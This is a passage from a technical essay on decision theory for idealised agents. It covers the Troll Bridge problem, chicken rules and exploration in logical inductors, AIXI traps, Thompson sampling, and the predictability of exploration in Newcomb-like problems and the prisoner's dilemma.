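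The size of the penalty for an explosion hardly matters either. Demski points out that the agent would still stay if the penalty were −0.000001 instead of −10, because it compares a certain loss of 0.000001 with 0. An agent that weighed the risk in the ordinary way would cross as long as it thought the bridge had more than about a one in ten million chance of holding. Demski considers this version much more damaging than the first, because the proof-based agent had no way to take a calculated risk, while this agent does and still makes what looks like a plain mistake.

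A commenter named Stuart objected to the first version that the argument depends on a detail of the agent's program, and would fail if the agent crossed by default when it found no proof. The argument also depends on how the second agent breaks ties. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action, and that the troll can be adapted to the agent anyway. If the agent crosses when there is a tie, the troll can blow up the bridge after a tie as well. He admitted that this weakens his complaint. In the adapted version, he can no longer accuse the proof-based agent of reasoning as if it controlled the consistency of PA, only of rejecting an action on circular grounds.

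No real agent sees every logical consequence of its beliefs. Demski says the argument needs only an agent that accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. Another commenter replied that Löb's theorem, as usually stated, doesn't apply to a search that can find only finitely many proofs. Demski agreed that the details get more complicated. A version of the theorem covers limited searches, but it needs further assumptions because such a search might miss the right proof.

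### From the chicken rule to random exploration

If the bridge is in fact safe, the agent could perhaps find this out by crossing now and then at random. But Demski thinks that crossing at random is also crossing for a dumb reason, since the agent isn't doing it because crossing is a good idea. So the troll should punish that too. He supports this by linking the chicken rule to random exploration through a chain of four rules:

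1. If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it takes it.
2. If its credence in an action is 0, it takes it.
3. If its credence in an action is below ε, it takes it.
4. With probability ε, it takes the action at random.

Rules 1 and 2 are the same if the agent gives credence 0 to exactly those statements it can refute. Rule 3, p-chicken, extends rule 2 from actions the agent can't condition on at all to actions it has taken so seldom that its credences conditional on them are probably poor. Under rule 3 the randomness comes from the agent's own credences, whereas under rule 4 it comes from outside the agent.

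The analogy is weakest between rules 2 and 3. An agent with sound logic never acts on rule 1 or 2, so the troll never does anything in the first two versions of the problem. An agent that follows rule 3 or 4 does explore, and if it explores by crossing, the troll actually blows up the bridge. The logic also differs. A reply under *musings on exploration* reports Eisenstat's observation that Löb's theorem fails if one replaces "is provable" with "has a credence of at least 0.95". The proof combines several steps of the form "A, and if A then B, so B". If each premise has a credence of only 0.95, the credence in B may be as low as 0.9, and it can drop further with every step.

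Demski avoids this by giving his exploring agent both kinds of rule. With a small probability, it flips a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise, it follows the rules for credences of 0, and then maximises expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. Suppose it is provable that crossing gives −10 in some round, and the agent crosses. Either it was exploring or PA is inconsistent, and the bridge blows up in both cases. Löb's theorem then applies as before. If the troll let the agent cross safely while exploring, the argument would fail, because an agent that had proved crossing to be bad could still cross safely by exploring.

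The agent can also use a logical inductor, much as LIEDT does. Demski claims that such an agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each round and seeming to have learned that the bridge is safe, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. He leaves out the proof of this claim, which he says is a little more complicated.

If the claim is right, the agent loses a lot of reward by refusing to cross. An agent that explores in 1 percent of rounds averages 9.85 a round while it prefers to cross, including losses from the explosions that exploring causes, and −0.05 once it has stopped. Exploring won't reveal its mistake either. From then on it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up every time, so its new experience is consistent with the proof.

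Alex Appel, who wrote *musings on exploration*, found an early sketch of this argument unconvincing and examined it in *Passing Troll Bridge*, where the result depends on the kind of inductor. If the inductor's credence in a statement jumps to 1 as soon as a proof of it appears, Appel expects the agent to stop crossing. The standard logical inductor doesn't guarantee such a jump, but Appel found an unexpected loophole that seems to allow the same failure. This supports Demski's claim but doesn't prove it for every logical inductor.

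### Why an ordinary reinforcement learner is a different case

A typical reinforcement learner estimates the value of each action from past rewards and sometimes explores at random. It doesn't reason about proofs, so a chicken rule doesn't apply to it. The troll can still blow up the bridge whenever the learner crosses while exploring.

Whether this learner ends up crossing depends on its first estimate of the reward for crossing. If that estimate is +5, it crosses because that looks best, receives +10, and keeps crossing. If the estimate is −1, it crosses only when it explores and gets −10 each time, so it never finds out that it could have crossed safely. Demski doesn't count this as Troll Bridge, because the logical agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs.

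A stricter troll could also blow up the bridge under any learner without a record of safe crossings. No learner could then build such a record, and all of them would fail. But they would be right to stay away from the bridge. Demski compares them to someone who stops putting a hand in the fire after getting burned every time.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) turns these two cases into tests. In a true instance of Troll Bridge, the agent must refuse to cross whatever its starting beliefs, and there must still be a sense in which it could cross safely. The ordinary learner fails the first test. With the stricter troll, it passes the first test but fails the second, because nothing it could do would get it across.

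### The comparison with the smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but EDT seems to advise against it because smoking is evidence of the lesion that causes cancer. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" and sets out the parallel as follows.

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Possible internal fault | a lesion | inconsistent logic |
| What the fault makes the agent do | smoke | cross |
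| What harm it causes | cancer | the explosion |
| What the agent concludes | it shouldn't smoke | it shouldn't cross |

The parallel is close because EDT and proof-based decision theory both evaluate an action by adding it to what the agent knows and working out what follows, as if the agent had observed itself acting.

Defenders of EDT have answers to the original problem. In the tickle defence, for example, a smoker who notices the urge to smoke learns nothing more by giving in to it. Demski has defended EDT against similar objections, but he says his defences don't work against Troll Bridge. One obstacle is that the agent has no equivalent of noticing the urge. It would have to find out beforehand that its logic is consistent, which PA can't prove if it is consistent.

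Eisenstat calls the argument "causally backwards" because it supposes that the agent crosses and infers what its proof search must have found, when the search determines whether the agent crosses. The inference is logically valid, but it isn't what people mean when they ask what would happen if the agent crossed. CDT avoids such inferences by cutting the links between an action and its causes, and an agent that could do so here would treat the consistency of PA as unaffected by crossing. But when Eisenstat wrote this, nobody had a good way to cut such links between mathematical facts.

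### Whether the agent or the bridge is at fault

Several commenters on Demski's post thought the agent's reasoning was sane. One argued roughly that if the agent crossed, it would have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. The bridge would therefore blow up, so the agent had better stay. Another commenter observed that, given its source code, the agent is reasoning correctly about the kind of agent it is.

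Demski answers with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the combination, so the move must be bad. The player has judged the move by what it would imply about their own skill, before working out its effect on the board. Demski argues that an agent shouldn't use an action as evidence of its own bad judgement while it is still deciding whether the action is bad.

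When the commenter who had defended the agent pressed Demski on this, he conceded that someone whose skill varies from day to day can sensibly take a foolish-looking move as a sign that more mistakes will follow. He still thinks this makes no sense if the move looks foolish *only because* the player expects to make mistakes after it. He could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent doesn't make this mistake, since it has an independent reason to stay: it never takes risks, and it can't prove that crossing is safe. But the probabilistic agent has no reason to think crossing is a bad idea until it finds the proof.

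Another comment offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Somebody who knows the agent's source code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. But when the agent is choosing whether to cross, it should consider only what crossing would cause. The agent can therefore be right about what crossing would *indicate* and still be wrong to base its choice on that. This doesn't settle the matter for people who think an agent should go by evidence alone. Demski reports that some supporters of proof-based decision theory see nothing wrong with an agent thinking that its action controls whether PA is consistent. They therefore consider the problem unfair, and he agrees that this is the crux.

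Appel thinks the problem is unfair for a different reason. In *musings on exploration*, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent's exploration step is active. Crossing is worth 1, staying 0.5, and the explosion 0. Appel argues that one could build such a troll for almost any method of learning by trial and error, whether the method explores at random, overestimates actions it hasn't tried, or gives actions extra credit for the information they would provide. The troll can look for that feature and punish it. People learn what causes what largely through randomised experiments, so Appel sees no reason to demand good results in an environment that specifically punishes experiments.

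Appel first made an exception for Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credence, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. This method has no separate exploration step for a troll to detect. But after a reader pointed out that it still randomises, Appel accepted that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses even though crossing isn't its highest-ranked action.

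This objection works well against a troll that punishes exploration. In Appel's first examples, the agent must start with too low an estimate of the value of crossing, and Demski excluded reinforcement learners because of the same dependence on starting beliefs. The objection is weaker against the proof-based versions, where the agent never explores and the troll never touches the bridge. In those versions, the agent refuses because of an experiment it would carry out only if its logic were broken.

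### Proposals for crossing

Dropping the chicken rule would stop the Troll Bridge argument, but it would also allow the spurious proofs the rule was meant to prevent, such as the one that makes an agent take $5 instead of $10. Demski calls this a catch-22. He considers spurious proofs far more common than troll bridges, so he doesn't think the rule is worth dropping without some other protection against spurious proofs.

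Appel's proposal in *Passing Troll Bridge* keeps the exploration step and changes the market inside the logical inductor. Like Garrabrant's construction, it uses a rich trader, but this one makes the agent cross. Whenever the market's expected utility for crossing would otherwise fall to about 0.5, the utility of staying, the trader buys shares that pay out if the agent crosses safely. It pays at most 51 cents for a share and nearly always receives $1, so it tends to grow richer.

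In an ordinary logical inductor, a proof that crossing leads to an explosion would defeat this trader, because other traders could bet unlimited amounts on the proved statement without risk and outbid everyone else. The agent would then believe the proof and stay. Löb's theorem needs this link from proof to behaviour. Appel removes it by limiting how many shares a trader can buy or sell at once, depending on the trader's wealth. The agent would then still cross even if there were such a proof, so the argument fails and the proof never appears.

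The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because a trader whose bets grow fast enough could exploit it. Appel calls the whole construction a "horribly hacky solution" but says that all the theorems in the original paper still hold for the modified market. The argument that the agent keeps crossing has a gap, because it relies on a conjecture that a gambler playing a losing game against a much richer opponent will probably never catch up. It also assumes that news of safe crossings reaches the market at least as fast as news of explosions.

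In a 2021 post, Demski objects to loosening an agent's respect for logic in this way. Every other consideration favours believing what one has proved, and a trader can make a risk-free profit from an agent that doesn't. It would also be odd if better reasoning made an agent's decisions worse. Demski wants an agent that gives full credence to whatever it proves and still crosses the bridge.

Demski suggests separating two quantities that EDT treats as one. The agent computes a conditional expectation from its credences, but it chooses using a counterfactual expectation, which is an independent estimate of what would happen if it took the action. He argues that the two must agree in practice, because otherwise someone could get the agent to accept a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. But they don't have to agree in every hypothetical case that comes up in a proof.

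Suppose the conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing are both +10. The argument again starts by assuming that crossing provably gives −10. Under this assumption, the conditional expectation falls to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at +10. The agent would then cross because it expects crossing to go well, which isn't a dumb reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. The assumption therefore no longer implies that crossing gives −10, and Löb's theorem can't be applied. Without a proof that crossing gives −10, the conditional expectation also stays at +10, so the two expectations never actually differ.

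A troll could punish any agent whose two expectations would differ in this way. Demski answers that such a troll would be punishing every agent that doesn't reason as EDT does. EDT doesn't cross either, so no agent could get across, and failing to cross would not be a mistake.

He said he had not yet built an agent of this kind. The example assumes that both expectations start at +10. A full theory would have to show how an agent learns counterfactual expectations that match its conditional ones, without forcing the match so strictly that the Troll Bridge argument works again. One of his ideas is a new sort of conditional bet whose price doesn't respond to a bare proof that one thing implies another. An agent using such bets would probably still need the chicken rule, but it could also cross because the bets favour crossing, and this possibility would block the argument.

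### How this differs from refusal at the ceiling

An agent that follows p-chicken refuses to pay in XOR blackmail because it is too certain that it will pay. It thinks paying is the better choice, but the rule overrides this preference. In the proof-based and probabilistic versions of Troll Bridge, the agent refuses to cross because it is certain that crossing would end badly, and given this belief, staying is the better choice. It isn't at all confident that it will cross. Its chicken rule never takes effect, and matters only because the agent uses it to explain why it might have crossed.

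Changing the payoffs therefore affects the two refusals differently. If the explosion were worth slightly more than staying, the probabilistic agent in Troll Bridge would cross, because every result of crossing would be better than staying. The agent in XOR blackmail would refuse just as often even if paying brought it a profit.

The two problems also differ in how the agent comes to refuse. In XOR blackmail, the predictor selects which letters the agent sees, and the agent's high credence that it will pay accurately summarizes how it answered those letters. The Troll Bridge agent needs neither a predictor nor any experience of the bridge, because it can reach its conclusion from its own source code before the first round. If Demski's claim about learning agents is right, it can reach the same conclusion after thousands of safe crossings.

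## Other ways to explore, and what they cost

P-chicken bases exploration on the agent's credence in its own actions. Some other methods do not, but Demski remarks that with a perfect predictor they "only fare a little better". The simplest is to explore at random, and the analysis of it here is not Demski's. Suppose that in a random 1 percent of rounds, the agent flips a coin to choose between its two actions. It then takes its preferred action in 99.5 percent of rounds and the other in 0.5 percent, however sure it is of what it will do, so this method puts no ceiling on the agent's credence in its own action. The result depends on whether the predictor can foresee the coin flip.

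### A coin that the predictor foresees

In transparent Newcomb, the agent still never takes both boxes when the large one is full, because the predictor takes the coin into account. If the agent wrongly believes that two-boxing would pay less than $1,000,000, it keeps one-boxing and wins an average of $995,005 a round. It also keeps seeing full boxes, whereas under p-chicken they stop appearing. If it correctly expects two-boxing to pay $1,001,000, it prefers to two-box, so it sees a full box only when the coin would make it one-box, and it wins an average of $5,995 a round.

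In XOR blackmail, the agent does observe both actions, but as in Demski's theorem, it learns to prefer paying. It pays in 99.5 percent of the rounds without a disaster. If the disaster has probability 0.0001, the agent loses about 0.995 a round, compared with 0.01 under p-chicken. It refuses only when the coin triggers a refusal and a disaster occurs in the same round, which happens about once in two million rounds.

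Exploring by the self-referential sentence Sₙ gives the same result, because a predictor that can run the agent can also work out whether Sₙ is true.

### A coin that the predictor cannot foresee

If the predictor can't foresee the coin flip, it has to predict what the agent would do without the coin. In XOR blackmail, an agent that normally pays then gets a letter in every round without a disaster. Paying costs it 1, but it loses nothing when the coin makes it refuse, so it learns to refuse. From then on, the letter comes only with a disaster, and the agent loses 2 if it refuses and 3 if it pays. Refusing is still better by 1, and the agent loses only about 0.0002 a round.

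The agent has to keep the two phases separate, because it mostly paid in the first, when there were no disasters, and mostly refuses in the second, when there always is one. A learner that pooled all the letters could conclude that refusing goes with disasters and gradually return to paying. LICDT avoids this because it looks only at exploration rounds, in which the coin makes payments and refusals equally likely in either phase. LIEDT avoids it only if it takes into account which action it was inclined to take.

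In transparent Newcomb, the same coin costs the agent the prize. An agent that normally one-boxes sees the large box full in every round. After about 200 rounds, the coin makes it take both boxes, and it receives $1,001,000. It learns that taking both pays $1,000 more and begins to prefer doing so, so the predictor leaves the large box empty from then on.

| | XOR blackmail, average loss (*d* = 0.0001) | Transparent Newcomb, long-run winnings |
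|---|---|---|
| P-chicken, ε = 0.01 | 0.01 | about $1,000 |
| Coin, foreseen | 0.995 | $995,005 or $5,995, depending on an untested belief |
| Coin, not foreseen | 0.0002 | $995 |

Demski's remark is roughly right for transparent Newcomb, where an agent using the coin keeps getting the million only if it doesn't learn what two-boxing pays. The remark is too simple for XOR blackmail, where a coin does much worse than p-chicken if the predictor foresees the flip and much better if it doesn't.

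Oesterheld and Demski think that artificial agents can nearly always randomise independently in practice. To foresee the result, a predictor would need the agent's source code, the exact state of its machine, and any random input, such as a video stream. But they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on that ability, because one can imagine an agent without such a source of randomness.

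### Exploring less and less

An agent that explores at a constant rate keeps losing reward to exploration forever, so one might let the rate shrink towards zero. But the agent must still explore often enough to bankrupt a rich trader like the one in Garrabrant's construction, whose bets keep the $10 bill looking worthless.

An exploration rate of 1/2ⁿ in round *n* is too low. The expected number of explorations over all time is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so a rich enough trader survives. A rate of 1/*n* looks better because the expected number, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. At that rate, the agent explores about 14 times in the first million rounds.

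But the trader can choose which rounds to bet in. If it bets only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent's exploration rates in those rounds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which again sum to 1. The agent could then go wrong in every one of those rounds, which is serious if they are important.

If the agent explores by p-chicken with a threshold of 1/*n*, traders can stop it from exploring in those rounds. A second trader buys shares in "the agent takes the $10" to keep the credence just above the threshold. The shares turn out to be worthless, but the trader spends only a little over $1 on them in total.

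Garrabrant's repair is to give every such set of rounds its own supply of exploration. Consider all the infinite sets of rounds that a fast program can pick out, and give each set *X* a positive weight *p*(*X*), with the weights adding up to 1. In round *n*, the agent explores with probability

rateₙ = Σ *p*(*X*) · *X*ₙ

where *X*ₙ is 1/*k* if round *n* is the *k*th member of *X*, and 0 if it isn't a member. On any one set, the expected number of explorations is at least *p*(*X*) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. The rate still goes to zero, because each *X*ₙ does.

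Suppose there were only two sets, all rounds with weight 0.9 and the powers of two with weight 0.1. In round 1,023, the agent would explore with probability 0.9/1,023, or about 0.0009. Round 1,024 is the tenth power of two, so the probability would be about 0.0109, some twelve times higher. But the guarantee is very slow, because the extra exploration for the powers of two adds up to one expected exploration only after 12,367 of them, when the round number has more than 3,700 digits.

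An agent that uses its own credences as its source of randomness has a further difficulty if it learns late whether it explored. One way to try to prove that it explores infinitely often on each set is to consider a trader that sells shares in "the agent explores". If the agent explored only finitely often, the trader would collect about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, up to a constant factor, and hardly ever pay out. But if the results are late, unsettled sales pile up and the trader's possible losses have no limit. If the trader waits for each result before selling again, it may sell too rarely. Suppose the result for round *n* arrives in round 2ⁿ and the exploration rate is 1/*n*. The trader then sells in rounds 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, and collects less than $2 in total.

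Garrabrant's rule resolves this if a fast program can compute a limit on the delay. Rounds 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on then form a set with its own weight, and the agent's exploration rate in the *k*th of these rounds is at least a fixed multiple of 1/*k*. The trader can wait for every result and still make unlimited gains, so the agent must explore infinitely often on this set and on any set that contains it.

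An extension of Demski's argument shows that p-chicken still runs into the refusals when its rate shrinks. Let the threshold in round *n* be the rate above. Whenever the agent sees a full box in transparent Newcomb, its credence in two-boxing is at least the threshold, or the predictor would have left the box empty. A trader that sells a share in "the agent two-boxes" at every full box collects at least the threshold each time and never pays out, so the thresholds in the full-box rounds must have a finite sum. The agent may see infinitely many full boxes, but the share of rounds in which it sees one goes to zero. In XOR blackmail, a shrinking threshold has the same bad effect as a smaller ε. With *d* at 0.0001, the agent would pay in 99 percent of rounds once the threshold had fallen to one in a million.

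### Exploring to find something out

*musings on exploration* argues that an agent should explore only when it expects the information to be worth what it gives up to get it. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined, explores this way. It starts with a prior probability for every computable environment, updates on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. It can therefore choose an experiment that gives less reward now if it expects better choices later to make up the difference.

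However, AIXI explores only as much as is optimal under its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad prior can stop it from ever trying an action. For any computable policy, they construct a "hell" environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. The bad prior mixes this environment with an ordinary prior in the ratio 1 to δ, where δ is a small positive number. While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence can change the ratio.

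With δ = 0.1, the agent's credence in the hell environment stays at 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so departing from the policy is worth at most 0.09 in expectation. If the policy brings an expected reward of 0.2, AIXI follows it forever, even if departing from it would in fact bring a reward of 1. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely. It learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it doesn't. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a similar result by pairing every environment in the prior with a copy that has a hell attached.

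Adding exploration to AIXI solves this problem, and Leike and Hutter mention that remedy, along with making the agent optimistic about what it hasn't tried. *musings on exploration* accepts that exploration steps work but prefers to let the agent defer to a human early on, when it suspects a trap. It expects later evidence to rule out most imaginary traps, since a law of physics that applies only when the agent takes one particular action would make a hypothesis needlessly complicated.

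AIXI, as usually defined, doesn't predict its own actions, so p-chicken has nothing to act on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most direct version that does, which uses one universal distribution for both actions and observations. It notes that people have usually assumed, without proof, that this version fails. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also predict their actions along with their observations, which leads them to reason as EDT does. If such an agent is sure it won't take some action, it again faces the problem of conditioning on an event with probability 0.

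Valuing information doesn't help with a perfect predictor either, because the predictor can foresee a planned experiment.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Some actions are too harmful to try even once. *musings on exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards when close to the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. If an agent takes a fatal action with probability 0.005 in each round, it has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. If the probability is instead 1/*n* in round *n*, starting from the second round, the chance of surviving through round *N* is 1/*N*, which approaches zero. At a rate of 1/2ⁿ, the agent has about a 29 percent chance of surviving forever, but it explores too rarely to learn reliably. When exploration is independent across rounds, any rate high enough to guarantee infinitely many trials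 also guarantees that the agent eventually takes the fatal action.

Agents without a separate exploration step can face the same conflict. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy almost surely converges to the best value available from wherever it has ended up. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs such an agent, Inq, which is more inclined to explore the more it expects to learn. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that such agents have to "try everything" infinitely often. Under fairly general assumptions, every conceivable event then either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent is therefore eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which the paper counts as being incapacitated. The optimality guarantee doesn't prevent this,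 because an agent that has ruined its prospects can still do as well as possible from there.

A commenter on *musings on exploration* suggests that an agent using a logical inductor could learn mostly by simulating the exploration of similar but simpler agents. Most agents would then never make an irrecoverable mistake themselves. Appel replies that this doesn't reduce exploration, because the standard rule still makes the agent explore infinitely often.

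Another commenter objects that whether something counts as a trap depends on how one describes uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 0.7 and otherwise to hell, while action B leads to each with probability 0.5. If the outcome is truly random, A is the better choice. If a hidden fact determines the outcome, the agent faces a trap, because it can learn the fact only by risking hell, but A is still the better choice. The commenter concludes that one can't expect an agent to survive every trap, only to choose well by its designers' current beliefs.

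### Thompson sampling

Under Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts as if it were true. Suppose it has credence 0.01 that the $10 bill pays $10 and 0.99 that it pays nothing. It tries the bill after about 100 rounds on average, and a single trial shows which hypothesis is right. The agent therefore explores only while it is uncertain, without a fixed exploration rate.

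*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap between a Thompson-sampling agent's value and the best available value goes to zero, for any countable class of environments that includes the true one. This holds even with a prior like the one that paralyses AIXI. In the example with δ = 0.1, about one draw in eleven comes from the ordinary part of the prior, so the agent will sometimes depart from the policy, and if the hell is real, it then loses everything. The paper also proves a stronger result, that the total reward the agent misses grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but that proof has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

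The proof also assumes that the random draws are independent of everything else. The troll that Appel came to accept as a threat to Thompson sampling responds to the draws, which violates this assumption, so the theorem doesn't protect the agent from it. In the refusal cases, the draws work like the coin, and the result again depends on whether the predictor can foresee them.

### Testing whatever promises more

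Oesterheld and Demski, with Vincent Conitzer, make exploration part of the definition of a rational agent. In each round, their agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. A hypothesis likewise recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to satisfy two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher than its rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It must have tested the hypothesis by doing what it recommends, and the sum of rewards minus promises over those tests must fall without limit.

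Suppose an agent always takes the $5 bill, with rewards of 0.5 for the $5 and 1 for the $10. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" predicts a higher reward than the agent's estimate of 0.5 in every round, so the agent has to test it. The prediction is correct in every test, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate must be 1, and by the first condition its average reward must also be 1, which requires taking the $10 in nearly every round.

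Oesterheld and Demski construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid, and collects the reward. A hypothesis that is pessimistic about the $10 can't block that option as Garrabrant's rich trader did, because a hypothesis stakes money only on the option it recommends, and the agent takes that option if the bid wins.

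Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that even one that has lost all its money can eventually bid again. In one version, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*n* · *i*²) in round *n*. This allowance serves as the exploration rate and, like Garrabrant's rate, shrinks towards zero but has an infinite total. Over a million rounds, the first hypothesis receives about 14.4. If it always recommends a worthless option and has to bid more than 0.5 to win, it can win at most 28 times in that time.

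Estimates also help the agent judge hypotheses fairly. If it compared them by average reward alone, a good hypothesis might look bad because the agent happened to test it in rounds with poor options. If the hypothesis can estimate lower rewards for those rounds, the low rewards don't count against it.

The theory doesn't judge an agent by its regret, which is how much more reward another option would have given. In Oesterheld and Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always one-boxes gets 0.75 when it could have had 1. An agent that always two-boxes gets only 0.25 but couldn't have done better by switching, so minimising regret would mean choosing the lower reward.

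The agent thus needs no separate exploration rule and no ceiling on its credence about its own action. In the original Newcomb's problem, it learns to one-box. But the two conditions imply that required tests also cause a problem in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, an application that is not from the paper. Take the hypothesis "when the large box is full, take both", with the highest possible promise, $1,001,000. The agent can never test it, because the predictor leaves the box empty whenever the agent would take both on seeing it full. An untested hypothesis has no bad record, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. In almost every full-box round, the agent must therefore estimate $1,001,000 and receive $1,000,000. It can't offset this by underestimating in the other rounds, since taking both boxes there always brings $1,000. To satisfy the first condition, the share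 of rounds with a full box must go to zero.

In XOR blackmail, the hypothesis "pay and lose 1" always turns out to be correct, so the agent learns to pay. Selection by the predictor misleads the agent much as it misleads LIEDT when the coin is foreseen.

Making tests part of rationality also doesn't make them safe, and the theory covers only agents that maximise the reward of the current decision. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* says the auction solves the problem of untaken actions but finds new difficulties when a plan takes several steps. Suppose an action leads to a coin flip on the second day and pays 15 for heads or 5 for tails on the third. A sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for it. If bidders must sell to anyone who offers more than they paid, another bidder can wait for the flip and buy the contract for slightly over 10 only after heads. The first bidder then gets about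 7.5 on average, so it bids less, and the agent may choose a worse action. If bidders can refuse to sell, one that starts out rich can hold on to long contracts and keep better planners from ever taking control.

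## Predictability and commitment

Even without rich traders or trolls, exploration that an agent can't foresee shows it only what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, not what happens when others expect that action. This matters in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor puts the money in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone.

### A reward for being expected to one-box

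Demski demonstrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which, as in the example near the start, the predictor consults only the agent's own logical inductor. Let *c* again be the inductor's credence that the agent will one-box. The agent's utility is

U = 10*c* − [the agent one-boxes]

with the same bracket notation as in XOR blackmail. An agent that reliably one-boxes has a *c* near 1 and earns 9 a round. One that reliably two-boxes has a *c* near 0 and earns 0. Yet Demski proves that LIEDT learns to two-box whenever it isn't exploring. Exploration makes its conditional expectations accurate, and it knows *c* before it acts, so these expectations approach 10*c* − 1 for one-boxing and 10*c* for two-boxing. Two-boxing is better by 1, whatever *c* is.

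| Credence *c* in one-boxing | Utility if the agent one-boxes | Utility if the agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 8.95 | 9.95 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.005 | −0.95 | 0.05 |

An agent with ε = 0.01 that explores by the sentence Sₙ and starts as a regular one-boxer begins in the top row, averaging about 8.96 a round. When it occasionally explores by two-boxing, the inductor hasn't predicted this, so *c* is still 0.995 and the agent gets 9.95. The agent learns that two-boxing yields 1 more and begins to two-box, and the inductor learns to predict this. The agent ends up in the bottom row, averaging about 0.05 a round, although every comparison that led it there was correct.

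Garrabrant describes the same failure in a problem where the agent gets a small reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if the predictor expects it to take the $5. He traces it to the fact that an agent can take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration step triggered. Others may foresee the action in one case but not the other.

The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate the agent. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 and 0 if only one defects), an opponent that cooperates with probability *c* gives the agent 2*c* for cooperating and 2*c* + 1 for defecting. The opponent doesn't predict the agent's exploratory defections, so the agent learns to defect.

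The problem disappears if the predictor foresees the agent's actual action, including any exploration the agent does not foresee. One-boxing then earns 9 and two-boxing earns 0. The agent learns both payoffs by exploring, so LIEDT and LICDT both one-box. The proposed remedies try to achieve this with a predictor no stronger than the agent.

### Letting others foresee the exploration

*Predictable Exploration* (2017), a forum post, starts with the most direct remedy, exploring with a pseudorandom source that is easy to predict. If the predictor can tell that the agent is about to explore by one-boxing, *c* is near 1 in that round, and the agent learns what reliable one-boxing earns.

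However, the agent's own inductor can then predict the exploration too, including which action the agent will take, so its expectations about the other action are again undefined or arbitrary.

Predictable actions also do badly in games. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent that foresees cooperation can defect. The agent gets 0 when it predictably cooperates and 1 when it predictably defects, so it learns to defect. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, every predictable move loses to a well-informed opponent, and an agent that explores only predictable moves never finds out how well random play would do.

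The proposed answer to this second difficulty is to explore over policies instead of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy can set the agent's probability of cooperating based on its credence that the other player will cooperate. *Predictable Exploration* gives the example of NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than that credence.

Suppose the other player cooperates with probability *x* and NicerBot knows this, so NicerBot cooperates with probability *x* + ε. The other player's average payoff is then

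1 + 2(*x* + ε) − *x* = 1 + *x* + 2ε

as long as *x* + ε is at most 1. The payoff rises with *x*, so it pays to cooperate with NicerBot. With ε = 0.01, the other player averages 1.02 if it never cooperates and 2.01 if it cooperates 99 percent of the time. Two NicerBots push each other's probability up until both cooperate fully. If an agent sometimes explores by being NicerBot, and the other player can see this and cooperates, the agent learns that being NicerBot works well and adopts the policy.

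This account has gaps. LIEDT and LICDT both defect against NicerBot, for the same reason that they two-box in Demski's problem. When they choose, they already know the credence that NicerBot's probability of cooperating depends on, and defecting raises their payoff by 1. A shrewder opponent might also defect, holding out for a bot that cooperates much more often than the opponent does. Such an opponent can teach the agent which policy to use by cooperating with some policies and defecting against others. Two NicerBots are also not in equilibrium, since either would get a slightly higher payoff by cooperating 99 percent of the time (2.01) than by always cooperating (2.00).

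### An early state chooses and a later state acts

The other difficulty was that exploration has to surprise the agent when it evaluates its options, but not the parties that respond to the agent. A logical inductor makes this possible because its predictions improve with more computation. It may easily predict after a million steps something it couldn't predict after a thousand.

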